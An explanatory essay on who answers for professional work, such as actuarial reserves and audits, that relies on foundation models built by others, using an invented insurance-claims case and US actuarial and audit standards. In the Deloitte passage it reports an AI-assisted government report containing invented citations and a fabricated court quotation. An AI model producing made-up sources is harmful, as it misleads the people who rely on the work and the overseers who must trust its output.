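# Professional responsibility for work that relies on foundation models built by others

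## From the model's developer to the professional who signs

Professional responsibility is the duty of a qualified person to answer for work that carries their name. An actuary signs an opinion on what an insurer owes, an auditor signs a report on a company's accounts, an engineer seals a drawing, and a doctor signs a prescription. Each belongs to a professional body that sets standards and can discipline members who ignore them, in serious cases by ending their right to practise. The signature matters because the people who rely on the work usually cannot check it themselves.

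Professionals have always relied on other people's work. Doctors act on results from laboratories they have never visited, and engineers calculate with software they did not write. Many now also rely on foundation models, which a company trains on very broad data and others reuse for many tasks. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Wang, Bugbee and colleagues (2026) point out in *The CAS AI Primer*, a Casualty Actuarial Society guide for actuaries in property and injury insurance, that most organisations lack the infrastructure or the data to build one, and so adapt models from third parties. Work signed by one person may therefore depend on several companies, and when it goes wrong it is unclear how much the signer is responsible for.

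### An invented case: 10,000 claims and one note

In an invented example, an insurer has 10,000 open injury claims from people hurt at work or on the road whom it is still paying or may have to pay. It hires a consulting actuary to estimate what those claims will still cost, and this estimate is called the reserve. The insurer holds assets to cover the reserve and records it in its accounts as a debt to claimants, so each dollar added to it reduces the year's pre-tax profit by a dollar.

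Claims that end in a lawsuit cost far more than claims that don't, and the early signs sit in the notes that claims adjusters type up after phone calls and visits. Nobody at the actuary's firm has time to read 10,000 files. The firm buys a product from a vendor, and the product sends each file to a large language model that another company developed. The model flags 12% of the claims as likely to end in a lawsuit. From older, settled claims the actuary has worked out an average remaining cost of $60,000 for claims that went to court and $20,000 for the rest. The reserve is then:

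1,200 × $60,000 + 8,800 × $20,000 = $72 million + $176 million = $248 million

An adjuster writes that a claimant is thinking about talking to a lawyer, and the model returns "likely lawsuit". The claim moves from the $20,000 group to the $60,000 group, which raises the reserve by $40,000. The actuary signs the total, and the insurer's accounts show $40,000 more debt and $40,000 less profit. Nobody would notice that difference in a reserve of $248 million. But if the model flags every such note as a likely lawsuit, and there are 200 such files among the flagged claims, the reserve is $8 million too high, a little over 3%, even though the flag on any single file looks reasonable. Missed lawsuits make the reserve too low and leave the insurer short of money it will need.

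If the actuary had computed the averages from older claims that the same model had flagged, a consistent misreading would already be reflected in the averages and would largely cancel out. A misreading that began after the actuary set the averages would not cancel out. So the actuary needs to know how the model reads notes and whether that has changed since last year.

The case resembles systems people have built. With funding from the Casualty Actuarial Society, Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, describe a prototype that uses an OpenAI model to extract variables such as injury severity and litigation risk from claim documents, at a cost of $0.50 to $5 a claim. Two reviewers graded its output on 20 synthetic claims and gave average scores of 4.01 and 4.22 out of 5. Those grades are weak evidence of how well it reads notes about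 lawsuits, because the reviewers were pharmacists, the documents were mostly medical, and litigation risk had lower confidence scores than injury severity. The team also concedes that its safeguards cannot fully prevent readings that are coherent but wrong. Blier-Wong (2026), in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, sketches nearly the same step, in which a language model turns a note into an indicator of legal representation for a reserving model. He warns of the same mistake, confusing a claimant who is considering legal advice with one who has hired a lawyer, and would send ambiguous notes to a person.

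### The chain

The chain from the model's training to the insurer's accounts has five parties. The developer trains the foundation model. The vendor builds and sells a product based on it. The deployer, here the actuarial firm, uses that product in its work. The professional is the actuary who signs. The intended user is whoever the actuary identifies as able to rely on the result, here the insurer's management. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the vendor the "deployer", while the EU's AI Act reserves that word for the organisation that uses the system. Real chains are often longer, with a cloud company hosting the model or one vendor building on another's product.

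| Party | Controls | Sees | Usually does not see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Training data, weights, release and retirement of versions | Its own tests and known failures | That anyone sets reserves with its model |
| Vendor | Instructions sent with each file, choice of model, cut-off for a flag | Its product's code and test results | Training data and, with closed models, weights; often the customer's final calculation |
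| Deployer | Whether to buy, which files go in, how much time staff get for review | The contract, the flags, past claims | The vendor's instructions, the developer's records |
| Professional | Method, averages, checks, whether to sign | The notes, the flags, the reserve | Everything upstream of the flags |
| Intended user | Whether to act on the report | The signed report, its own claim files | Nearly everything about the model |

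*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, finds that developers of foundation models may lack the real-world data held by companies further down the supply chain, while those companies have limited insight into how the developer designed the model. Cobbe and colleagues, whom the review cites, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the chain beyond which nobody can see who decided what. Outside insurance, employers who buy AI hiring tools also depend on their vendors and lack the means to assess how the model was trained, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026).

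People also feel less responsible for what they cannot see. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which draws on earlier interviews with engineers, describes companies that take responsibility only for the components they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. Scholars call this the problem of "many hands". In the invented case, every company could defend its own component even though the reserve was off by $8 million.

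### What the professional cannot inspect

Training data was among the most opaque topics in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 developers on what they disclose. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though the two are not directly comparable because the team had changed its criteria. The actuary therefore cannot tell whether the model learned about injury claims from American court reports, British newspapers or anything relevant at all. Wan and colleagues also found no company that adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. An actuary who tries the model on old claims has a similar worry, because, as Blier-Wong notes, claims held back for testing may already have been in the provider's training data.

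**Weights** are the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. With a closed model, the developer keeps them, and the vendor only sends and receives text. With an open-weight model, the deployer can hold its own copy, an option that Lieberthal and colleagues built into their prototype. A deployer with a local copy can establish which model ran but cannot tell from the copy why the model flagged a particular claim. The actuaries' primer acknowledges that these models are often black boxes even to the people who made them.

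**Hidden instructions.** Developers and vendors put text in front of each request, and the customer never sees it. In the invented case, the vendor uses this text to define "likely to end in a lawsuit". Suppose the vendor designed the product for claims managers, who use it to decide which claimants to phone first. Missing a lawsuit costs them much more than making an unnecessary call, so the vendor sensibly instructs the model to flag claims when in doubt. The same instruction inflates a reserve based on those flags. Hidden instructions also change without notice. Three times in 2025, users of the X platform encountered a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified prompt. The company blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

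Several companies may host the same model and run it differently. Some round the weights to save memory, which can alter the answers. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, looked at seven hosting companies and found one that publishes the precision it uses. They also note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not. Such a filter could plausibly flag claim files that describe assaults or amputations.

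Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine developers they scored offer dated or versioned model names, but none publishes information that would let an outsider confirm that the model answering today is the one in the safety report. Six of the nine have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. One rater did the scoring, from public documents and ordinary access, so a large customer may well get more by contract, but an actuary who buys through a vendor is rarely a large customer. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which the developer hasn't replaced the model or changed its label, but the configuration may no longer be the one that was evaluated. According to Blier-Wong, a provider can also alter how much computation a model uses for reasoning without changing the version that customers see.

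Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, queried 189 model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, on 29 of the services. None were at OpenAI, where they tracked 19 services, and 34 of the 37 involved open-weight models. Two hosts declined to give details when asked about suspected changes. The method also picks up harmless hardware changes, and it works only on services that return the probabilities behind their answers. On this evidence, most services go months without changing, but the actuary has no easy way to learn whether theirs is one of them.

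### Four things "responsible" can mean

Suppose the insurer discovers the $8 million. Someone will ask who is responsible, and the question has at least four answers.

The adjuster wrote loosely, the developer trained a model that does not clearly distinguish thinking about a lawyer from hiring one, the vendor never drew the distinction in its instructions, and the actuary accepted the flags. If any one of them had acted differently, the overstatement might not have happened. Each party's share in the error is even harder to determine once a vendor has adapted the model itself. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is because nobody can cleanly separate the contributions to the result.

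Fewer parties *had the power to prevent the mistake*. The vendor could have added a sentence to its instructions. The actuary could have read a sample of the 1,200 flagged claims. Since 200 of them, one in six, are misreadings, a random 30 would on average have turned up five. Lawsuits that the model missed are harder to find. If there are 200 among the 8,800 unflagged claims, the actuary has to read about 44 files to expect to find one. The developer, who did not know that anybody was using its model for reserves, could have done little about this particular mistake.

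Only the actuary answers to a professional body for the work, since neither the developer nor the vendor is a member. An actuary who checked nothing has something to explain even if the reserve turned out to be accurate by luck, while one who took proper care may have a good answer even if the reserve was inaccurate.

*Paying for it.* Contracts, insurance policies and courts decide who pays, and they need not follow the other three. In American product liability, as Wang, Selbst and colleagues describe it, everyone in the chain of sale can be liable to the injured person, and the court lets them sort out among themselves who finally pays. So a company can owe money for a defect it did not cause and could not have caught.

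Much of the confusion about AI and the professions comes from mixing up these senses of responsibility. "The human remains responsible" is true in the sense that the professional answers to their professional body. It doesn't settle who caused the error, who could have stopped it or who pays for it, though a vendor who repeats the phrase may hope that it does.

### Duty at one end, access at the other

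The actuary has a duty to understand the tool but has about the least access to it of anyone who works with it. The developer has that access but does not know how the tool is being used. Reed and colleagues, drawing on work by Fraser and Suzor, hold that accountability makes sense only where one party both knows of a risk and can control it, but in this chain one company has the knowledge and another has the control.

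One argument for giving developers more responsibility is that they alone control the core system, and everyone depends on a few of them. Wang, Selbst and colleagues agree that developers have this power, and they do not think upstream companies should be exempt. But the law mostly limits liability to harm that a party could have foreseen, and the maker of a general-purpose tool cannot foresee most uses. Courts do not hold telephone makers liable, for example, for crimes that people plan by phone.

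Another reply is that the developer and vendor should tell the actuary more. How much that helps depends on why the actuary doesn't know about a risk, and Reed and colleagues give several reasons. Companies hold back what they know, probably for commercial confidentiality, and disclosure duties could fix that. Sometimes a company does not realise it has created a risk, so it has nothing to disclose. Other risks arise only when tools and data are combined. The instruction to flag when in doubt is sound in a tool for claims managers, and the actuary's averages are sound for claims that really went to court. The $8 million comes from putting the two together, so no document the developer could write would mention it.

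The actuary's position differs here from that of the doctor who relies on a laboratory. The doctor cannot inspect the laboratory either, but the laboratory knows what its blood test is for and reports the result in terms made for that purpose. A language model's developer has made no such promise about lawsuits. The actuary does have the notes, the flags and, in time, the true outcome of each claim, and can decide whether to sign and what to say about the model when signing.

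## Relying on another party's model and saying so

American actuaries have a written rule for signing work that depends on a model somebody else built. They may rely on the model if they make a reasonable attempt to understand it and tell readers how far they relied on it. The rule was developed for earthquake and hurricane models about two decades before ChatGPT.

An insurer can price car insurance from its own past claims, because thousands of accidents happen every year. Past claims are little help with a hurricane that hits a given stretch of coast once a century. For such risks insurers turned to catastrophe models, which simulate many possible storms or earthquakes and estimate the damage to the buildings an insurer covers. Most of the people who built these models were scientists and engineers, and the actuaries who used them to set prices could not judge the science. The Actuarial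 Standards Board, which writes the standards of practice (ASOPs) for US actuaries, took up the problem in the late 1990s and in June 2000 approved Standard 38, *Using Models Outside the Actuary's Area of Expertise*, for property and casualty insurance only. Hurricane models also came to be officially vetted, so the actuary was not the only person checking them.

By 2010 actuaries in every branch were using models, and the results were appearing in financial statements. The Actuarial Standards Board asked for a general standard, went through four public drafts, and adopted *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56*, *Modeling*, in December 2019. It has applied to work since October 2020.

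### What Standard 56 asks of the actuary

The board defines a model as a simplified representation of real-world relationships and allows for "non-quantitative" concepts, so a tool that reads text can count as a model. *Actuarial Professionalism Considerations for Generative AI*, a paper by the American Academy of Actuaries' Committee on Professional Responsibility that was reprinted in *Contingencies*, concludes that "GenAI is a model; thus ASOP No. 56 applies." The paper is not binding. It covers uses common in mid-2024 and excludes minor incidental use, such as help with writing.

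The standard applies where relying on the model's output has a material effect for the intended user. In the hypothetical case of the 10,000 injury claims, the reserve would be $200 million if every claim were assigned the lower average, but it is $248 million with the model's lawsuit flags. That $48 million difference is material.

Before using a model, the actuary should confirm that it reasonably meets the purpose of the assignment. Anyone who communicates its results should understand its basic operations, its major sensitivities, and any known weaknesses or gaps in data that matter to the result (section 3.2). This ordinary duty assumes that the actuary can find these things out.

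Section 3.4 deals with the actuary who can't. If someone else designed, developed or modified the model, and the actuary has limited ability to get information about it or to understand its workings, the actuary should disclose the extent of the reliance. The actuary should also make "a reasonable attempt to have a basic understanding of the model", covering four points as appropriate:

- the designer's or developer's original intended purpose
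- the model's general operation
- its major sensitivities and dependencies
- its key strengths and limitations

The rest of the standard still applies as far as practical. The American Academy of Actuaries' Pension Committee, in *Modeling—for Pension Actuaries* (2023), reads section 3.4 to mean that an actuary who has full access to a model and fully understands it has nothing to disclose. No customer has both full access to a closed language model and full understanding of it.

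Actuaries may also rely on experts in the fields behind a model. Section 3.5 suggests considering whether these people are experts in the right field, whether other experts have reviewed the model and whether they disagree about it, whether it has been certified to an industry or regulatory standard, and whether the science is likely to produce useful models for this purpose. These considerations suit a hurricane model, but it is less clear who the expert on lawsuit flags would be. The developer's researchers know how the model was trained, the vendor's engineers know the product, and an experienced claims lawyer knows which injured people sue. An actuary who relies on any of them should disclose that too.

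In section 3.6, the board separates testing a model from validating its output. The Pension Committee explains that testing checks whether someone built the model correctly, while validation checks whether its results represent the real thing. Testing can include checking formulas, changing an assumption to see whether the output moves as expected, and comparing a new run with earlier ones. For validation, an actuary might run the model on old claims and see which ones went to court. Nobody outside the developer can check the formulas inside a closed language model, so actuaries using one must rely mostly on validation, for instance by sampling files or comparing a second model's answers. The Committee on Professional Responsibility says an actuary who follows the standards cannot use an unvalidated result and say, "Well, that's what the model told me!" The committee also wants fresh validation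 each time a generative model produces new data for an ongoing process, which for the reserve would mean every year or every quarter.

Section 3.6.4 allows the actuary to rely on others for governance and controls, meaning the procedures that keep a model calculating reliably, and the Pension Committee considers it unnecessary to disclose this reliance in the report. Its example is a firm that relies on a software vendor to maintain and test its pension valuation program. Omitting the disclosure seems reasonable for software that changes in numbered releases. With a language model, however, the vendor's controls determine whether the model or its hidden instructions changed between last year's reserve calculation and this year's, and a reader of the report would want to know whether they did.

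The report should state the model's intended purpose, its material limitations and known weaknesses, and the extent of reliance on other people's models and on experts (section 4.1). It should also disclose material inconsistencies among assumptions and any unreasonable output that results from combining them. Section 4.2 adds disclosures for cases where a law prescribed the method, the actuary disclaims responsibility for something another party selected, or the actuary departed materially from the standard. Section 4.3 does not require the actuary to disclose confidential information. If the vendor's contract forbids the actuary to describe the product's instructions or error rates, the insurer can learn little from a compliant report beyond the fact that a model was used.

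### Are the flags data?

Two older standards are also relevant. Standard 23 covers data quality, and the Committee on Professional Responsibility describes it as applying to numerical, census or classification information, not general or qualitative information. An adjuster's free-text note would therefore fall outside it, but the words "likely lawsuit" next to a claim number look like a classification. Standard 56 also includes output from other models in its definition of data, so the language model's flag becomes data when it enters the reserve calculation.

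The label matters because an actuary can disclaim more responsibility for data than for a model. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 41* (2010), on communications, allows actuaries to rely on other sources for data "without assuming responsibility for them", but they have to define the extent of the reliance, for example by stating whether they checked the data for reasonableness. Standard 23 also asks them to disclose where the data came from, whether they reviewed it and if not why not, what concerns remain, and what they did about questionable values. An actuary who called the flags purchased data could disclose all this and still decline responsibility for them.

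Whether the actuary can treat the model's output as data under Standard 23 ought to depend on who ran the model. Suppose the insurer's claims department had bought the product for its own purposes and sent the actuary a spreadsheet with a column of flags. The flags would then be data from the client, and Standard 23 would fit well enough. In the invented case, though, the actuary's firm picked the product and fed the files into it. Standard 56 expressly covers actuaries who select or use a model, including one that others developed, and it still applies if the actuary calls the output data.

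### Can an actuary disclaim a model they chose?

Standard 41 makes a second exception, for assumptions and methods. The actuary who issues a report is responsible for every material assumption and method in it unless the report identifies someone else as responsible. If another party selected an assumption or method and it doesn't conflict significantly with what the actuary would consider reasonable, the actuary has nothing to disclose. If it does conflict significantly, the report must disclose the conflict. If the actuary isn't qualified to judge it, or couldn't do so without substantial extra work beyond the assignment, the report should disclose that.

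The provision covers only choices imposed by another party, such as a growth rate that an insurer's management insists on or a model that a client insists on. So although that last case seems to fit a black box, it doesn't cover the claims product, which nobody imposed on the actuary. The American Academy of Actuaries' discussion paper *The Roles of the Actuary in the Selection & Application of Actuarial Models* (2022) makes the same distinction. It holds the actuary typically responsible for the appropriateness of the model, except for methods or assumptions that the client or employer prescribed. The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline, which handles complaints against US actuaries, allows reliance on other sources with proper disclosure, but considers that an actuary who signs a piece of work takes full overall responsibility for it.

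A better argument for the actuary is that choosing a product is different from choosing everything inside it. The vendor decided that the model should flag a claim when in doubt, and that instruction works like an assumption in the reserve. So perhaps the actuary answers for buying the tool and the vendor for the instruction. But disclaiming the instruction gives the actuary little protection, at least against the profession's own standards; how a court would treat the disclaimer is a separate question. Section 4.3 of Standard 41 requires an actuary who disclaims an assumption to disclose what it was, who set it and why that party set it. The actuary can hardly do this if the vendor keeps the instruction hidden. If the vendor reveals it, the actuary can see that it suits phone calls better than reserves, and has to correct for it or explain the conflict.

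In Hulme's *Professionalism in the Age of AI*, an article in the Academy's magazine, the actuary Joyce Hwu raises the possibility that AI itself now counts as another "party". It shouldn't if the point of naming a party is to tell readers who will answer for the choice, because a language model can't explain itself to a disciplinary board or compensate anyone.

### The 2026 redraft

The Actuarial Standards Board has been revising Standard 41 in public since 2022. Its second draft, *Proposed Revision of Actuarial Standard of Practice (ASOP) No. 41*, which it approved in October 2024, refers to the Standard 56 disclosures that apply "when relying on another party and thereby disclaiming responsibility for models". Read literally, this suggests that an actuary who discloses reliance on a vendor's model has also disclaimed responsibility for it. Section 3.4 of Standard 56 calls for disclosure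 of the reliance and an attempt to understand the model, but it does not mention disclaiming responsibility.

A third draft followed in March 2026, with comments due by 1 June, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *ASB Approves a Third Exposure Draft of a Proposed Revision of ASOP No. 41* (2026). Under its section 3.6, signers who disclose nothing to the contrary would take responsibility for the opinion and for "all material assumptions and methods". In the American Academy of Actuaries' *Comments on Third Exposure Draft of Proposed Revision of ASOP No. 41* (2026), three pension committees accept that default but want more room for exceptions, because a health actuary and a pension actuary may each sign for only part of a report. Models do not appear in the default as the committees quote it. An actuary could argue that a model is neither an assumption nor a method, but that argument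 seems weak for a tool that sorts claims into two price groups.

The board's draft would let actuaries leave out some disclosures when they judge that the intended users will know enough without them. Kent (2026), writing for the Academy's Casualty Practice Council, accepts this for a meeting with executives who already know the background, but not for an actuarial report, because regulators, auditors and examiners also read reports without being intended users. In the invented case, if the actuary had told the insurer's management about the claims tool over the phone, the draft might allow the actuary to leave this out of the report, and the insurer's outside auditor would never learn that a language model moved $48 million.

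The Actuarial Standards Board's *Comments on proposed ASOP No. 41 revision* (2026) page lists 21 letters on the third draft, including one each from Allstate and Verisk Analytics, which sells data and models to insurers. The 2010 text applies until the board adopts a new version. Standard 56 does not seem to be next to be revised. The American Academy of Actuaries' *ASB Annual Report 2025* (2026) announcement does not name it among the standards under revision, though the announcement also mentions nine others without giving their numbers. There is no separate standard for AI, and the board's chair, Laura Hanson, told Hulme that the existing ones still require the same level of professionalism.

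The draft *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025), from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), would give state insurance regulators access to outside models used in functions that directly affect consumers, including claims. That would probably cover the vendor's product when a claims manager uses it to decide whom to phone, but possibly not when an actuary uses it to set a reserve. NAIC working-group papers (2026) add that registering vendors would not relieve insurers of their own obligations. Insurers would still have to validate that a model suits their use and secure access to the necessary information by contract. The contract requirement could help a consulting actuary, who can ask for information through a client with more leverage over the vendor.

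### Section 3.4 and the claims tool

The actuary can begin by asking the vendor what its product was originally for, which was to help claims managers decide whom to phone first. This is the most valuable question to ask, because anyone who knows that purpose can guess that the tool errs on the side of flagging.

The model's general operation is not hard to understand either. The actuary should find out whether the model labels a claim directly or the vendor converts a score into a flag at some cut-off, and whether the model reads the whole file or only the latest notes. A vendor can answer these questions without disclosing much.

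To test the model's sensitivity, the Committee on Professional Responsibility suggests varying the inputs systematically and watching the outputs. The actuary could take 50 real notes that mention a lawyer and make two versions of each, one in which the claimant is thinking about hiring a lawyer and one in which the claimant has hired one. If the flag almost never changes, the model isn't distinguishing between two cases that differ in cost by $40,000 a claim. The committee also suggests a simple proxy model, which here could be a rule that flags only notes recording that a claimant has a lawyer. The actuary could then read the files where the rule and the language model disagree. An error of one percentage point in the share of claims flagged affects 100 claims and therefore $4 million.

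Dependencies include the developer's model, the vendor's instructions and the habits of the adjusters who write the notes. If the insurer tells its adjusters to record every mention of a lawyer, the number of flags will rise even if no more claimants intend to sue.

The main strength is that the tool reads every file. Its known limitations are the over-flagging and the lawsuits it may miss.

Suppose the actuary does this work, reads 30 of the flagged files and finds five that don't belong there. A disclosure might then read:

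> To estimate how many of the 10,000 open claims will end in a lawsuit, I relied on [vendor]'s claims tool, which uses a large language model from [developer]. My firm chose the tool. The vendor designed it to help claims managers decide whom to contact first, and says it instructs the model to flag a claim when in doubt. Before any correction, the flags added $48 million to the reserve. I read 30 of the 1,200 flagged files and judged that five should not have been flagged, so I reduced the reserve by $8 million, to $240 million. Thirty files is a small sample, and the right reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about $3 million to $17 million. I did not check the 8,800 unflagged claims for lawsuits that the tool missed. Every 100 missed lawsuits would add $4 million to the reserve. I do not know what data the developer trained the model on or which wordings in a note most affect its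 answers. The vendor would not confirm whether the model or its instructions changed during the year. I take responsibility for the decision to use this tool and for the reserve.

The standards don't require the dollar figures. An actuary could try to satisfy section 4.1(e) with a much shorter statement, such as "We relied on a third-party AI model to classify claims and did not review its internal workings." But an insurer's management can do little with that sentence. From the longer version, management can see how much money depends on the tool, and it will probably ask why the actuary read no unflagged files, which is a fair question. The board doesn't define "extent of reliance", so how useful the disclosure is depends mostly on how conscientious the actuary is.

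### Where the rule strains

Section 3.4 assumes that the model's designer had a specific purpose in mind. A hurricane modeller does, and can explain which features of a storm or a building affect the results most. The designer of a general-purpose model can only say that it has no particular purpose, which doesn't help the actuary. The claims product avoids this problem only because a vendor narrowed the model to one job. If the actuary had pasted the notes into a general chatbot instead, there would be no designer to ask about lawsuits, and the purpose would be whatever the actuary typed. The rule therefore works better for products than for the raw model, even though the underlying model is the same.

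The gap is wider for sensitivities. The developer has never tested its model on adjusters' notes and doesn't know which phrases make it more likely to label a claim "likely lawsuit". So when the actuary asks for the model's major sensitivities, the information may not exist until someone runs that test.

This creates a perverse incentive, since section 3.2 refers to *known* weaknesses. An actuary who tests 50 altered notes and finds a problem has to disclose it, while one who never tests has less to report. The duty to validate in section 3.6 ought to prevent this, but actuaries have a good deal of discretion over how much validation is enough, and the standard lets them weigh the cost of reducing a risk against the benefit. In this case the judgment is easy, because reading 30 files takes perhaps a day or two and the error was $8 million. It is harder when the model feeds 20 different assumptions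 and each matters a little.

Reproducing the work is also a problem. Standard 41 calls for enough detail about methods and data that another qualified actuary could appraise the work. The Committee on Professional Responsibility warned that generative AI results are not always accurate or reproducible. An actuary who cannot rerun the flags next year can give a colleague only the saved output. Tim Geddes, a member of the disciplinary board, told Hulme that actuaries may have to find ways of questioning these tools as they would question human staff. That may be reasonable, but a model's explanation of its own answer isn't evidence of how it reached that answer.

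The Financial Reporting Council, which sets technical standards for UK actuarial work, requires in its Technical Actuarial Standard 100 that models be fit for their purpose and have enough controls and testing for intended users to rely on the results. It uses "must" where the US board mostly uses "should". The practical difference is smaller than this suggests, because Standard 56 also expects the actuary to confirm that a model reasonably meets its purpose. But the British wording makes it clearer that disclosing a model's unfitness does not excuse using it.

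### When the disclosure comes last

A 2025 report by Deloitte's Australian firm shows what can happen without such a rule. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned it, for about A$440,000, to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers who fail to meet their welfare obligations, and published it in July. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who works on health and welfare law, noticed that the report cited academic works that don't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. The *Australian Financial Review* reported the errors in August.

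In early October the department published a corrected version, in which Deloitte first disclosed that it had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to the corrected report, the department had licensed the tool and hosted it on its own cloud account. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed. Rudge was less sure, because in places the new version replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had never been based on any particular evidence.

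Under something like Standard 56, readers would have learned about the tool in July. Disclosure alone would not have removed the false references, since a report can truthfully disclose AI use and still cite books nobody wrote. Checking the references would have removed them. Looking one up takes minutes, which is partly why an outsider found these errors within weeks. Misread claim notes are much harder to spot. They show up years later, when claims close for less or more than the reserve allowed, and by then the difference has many other possible explanations. An outsider like Rudge is unlikely to catch them, so the reader of a reserve report depends more on the actuary's own checks and on an honest account of them.

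### Disclosure costs trust

Professionals who volunteer that they relied on a model may be trusted less for it, which is a problem for any rule that depends on voluntary disclosure. *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments on whether people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI. The tasks included communication, analysis and creative work, and the people disclosing included supervisors, professors, analysts and investment funds. In every experiment, those who disclosed AI use were trusted less than those who did not. Schilke and Reimann attribute this mainly to a loss of legitimacy, because people saw work done with AI as less proper. Rewording the disclosure or making it mandatory didn't remove the effect. People who had favourable attitudes to technology or believed the system was accurate reacted less strongly, but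 they still lost some trust. However, trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it.

These were mostly one-off judgements in staged scenarios. An insurer's finance director who has worked with the same actuary for ten years may react differently, especially to a disclosure that puts dollar figures on the uncertainty. If the flags are unreliable, management should trust the reserve a little less, and the disclosure is meant to let it do so. But readers may lose as much trust in an actuary who tested the tool and corrected for its errors as in one who used it without testing it, or more if the second doesn't disclose using it.

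So an actuary who follows section 3.4 carefully may be worse off for it, while one who treats the tool as a minor aid not worth mentioning suffers only if someone finds out, which is unlikely for a reserve. Exemptions for incidental use and for users who supposedly already know enough make silence easier to justify. Judging by the experiments, mandatory disclosure will not make readers like AI any better. But the board could make silence riskier by requiring every report to contain a statement on reliance, with the word "none" where the actuary relied on no outside model. An omission is easy to excuse as a matter of judgement, but writing "none" in a report that relies on $48 million of flags would be a signed false statement.

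## Relying on someone else's inspection

The reader of a reserve report learns from an honest disclosure what the actuary did not check. The reader would be better off if somebody competent had checked those things and the actuary could rely on that person's work. Auditors have had to rely on other people's work for decades, because a large company's accounts depend on property valuations, payroll bureaus and subsidiaries in other countries, and the firm that signs the audit opinion can't inspect all of them.

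The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, has a separate rule for each of these situations. The rules differ in what the auditor must find out about the other party and whether the auditor can hand over any responsibility.

### Hiring a specialist

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1210*, a specialist is a person or firm with special skill in a field other than accounting or auditing. An audit firm that hires one is still responsible for the whole opinion. It has to assess the specialist's licence or certification, experience and reputation, and must not use the work if the specialist lacks the necessary skill. It also has to assess whether the specialist has ties to the company under audit. The two sides document which of them will test the data, evaluate the assumptions and evaluate the methods. The auditor then compares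 the specialist's report with the other evidence. If the report contains disclaimers that limit its use, or the specialist had no reasonable basis for an important assumption, the auditor ordinarily has to do more work.

PCAOB staff acknowledge in *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) that a specialist's work is often not entirely transparent to the auditor, who may lack both full access and the training to follow it. They don't expect the auditor to redo the work. When the specialist works for the audited company, the auditor tests the company's own data, evaluates whether outside data are relevant and reliable, and judges whether the main assumptions are reasonable and the methods appropriate.

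The staff list actuaries among these company specialists and insurance reserves among the estimates that often involve them. In the invented case, the insurer's outside auditor would therefore be relying on the actuary, who is relying on the claims tool. The auditor would give an experienced actuary with no other ties to the insurer lighter scrutiny, like the pension actuary in one of the staff's examples. But the auditor would still have to assess the flags, which add $48 million to the reserve. The actuary's admission that nobody read the unflagged files would be an obvious place to start.

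The rule fits an experienced claims lawyer much better than a language model or its vendor. The model can't be the specialist because it is neither a person nor a firm. The vendor is a firm, but its skill is in software, and it has an interest in the tool looking good. An actuary who borrowed the rule could hire a claims lawyer to read 200 files and mark those that look likely to go to court. The actuary can check the lawyer's credentials, and the lawyer has no stake in the tool. This would inspect only the model's answers, but those are what enter the reserve.

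### Relying on a supplier's auditor

Many companies send their payroll to an outside processor. The PCAOB's *AS 2601* calls such a supplier a service organisation and gives the customer's auditor several ways to gain assurance about its work. If the customer recalculates a sample of pay slips itself, the auditor can test that check. The auditor can also visit the processor and test its controls, meaning the procedures that prevent or catch errors. Or the auditor can use an assurance report that the processor commissions from its own auditor. A processor with 500 customers can then provide the same report to all their auditors instead of hosting 500 visits.

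The customer's auditor has to ask about the reputation of the processor's auditor, decide whether the tests are relevant to the customer's accounts, and judge how much assurance they give. An auditor who can't get enough evidence has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. The opinion must not cite the assurance report as part of its basis because, according to the PCAOB, the processor's auditor never examined any part of the customer's accounts, so the two auditors have no shared task to divide.

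If the vendor of the claims tool commissioned a report like this, the report would open with a description of the vendor's **controls** and the objective of each one. One objective might be that staff change the instructions sent to the model only after a test and an independent sign-off. The vendor stays responsible for the description even if the auditor drafts it. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and whether the controls, if followed, would achieve the objectives.

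Some reports stop there and describe the controls as they stood on a single date. They help a customer's auditor plan the audit but give no evidence that anyone followed the procedures. A fuller report adds the auditor's tests, with enough detail about their nature, timing and extent for a reader to judge them. For example, if the vendor changed its instructions 40 times during the year, the auditor might pick 25 of those changes and look for a test record and a sign-off on each.

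Two of the 25 had no sign-off. The auditor has to report these **exceptions**, along with their cause and any correction the auditor learned of. At that rate, about three of the 40 changes went out without approval, and the actuary still wouldn't know whether any of them made the model flag more claims. The PCAOB's sample wording for a serious deficiency happens to fit AI vendors well. It describes a supplier that changes its programs with no independent review and no required testing before release.

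The period the tests cover matters too. If the auditor's tests ran from January to September and the actuary processed the files in December, the auditor has not examined the three months that matter most. Under the PCAOB's rule, a test gives less support if it covers a shorter period or took place longer ago. Suppliers often cover the gap with a letter stating that nothing important has changed, but the letter is only the supplier's own assurance.

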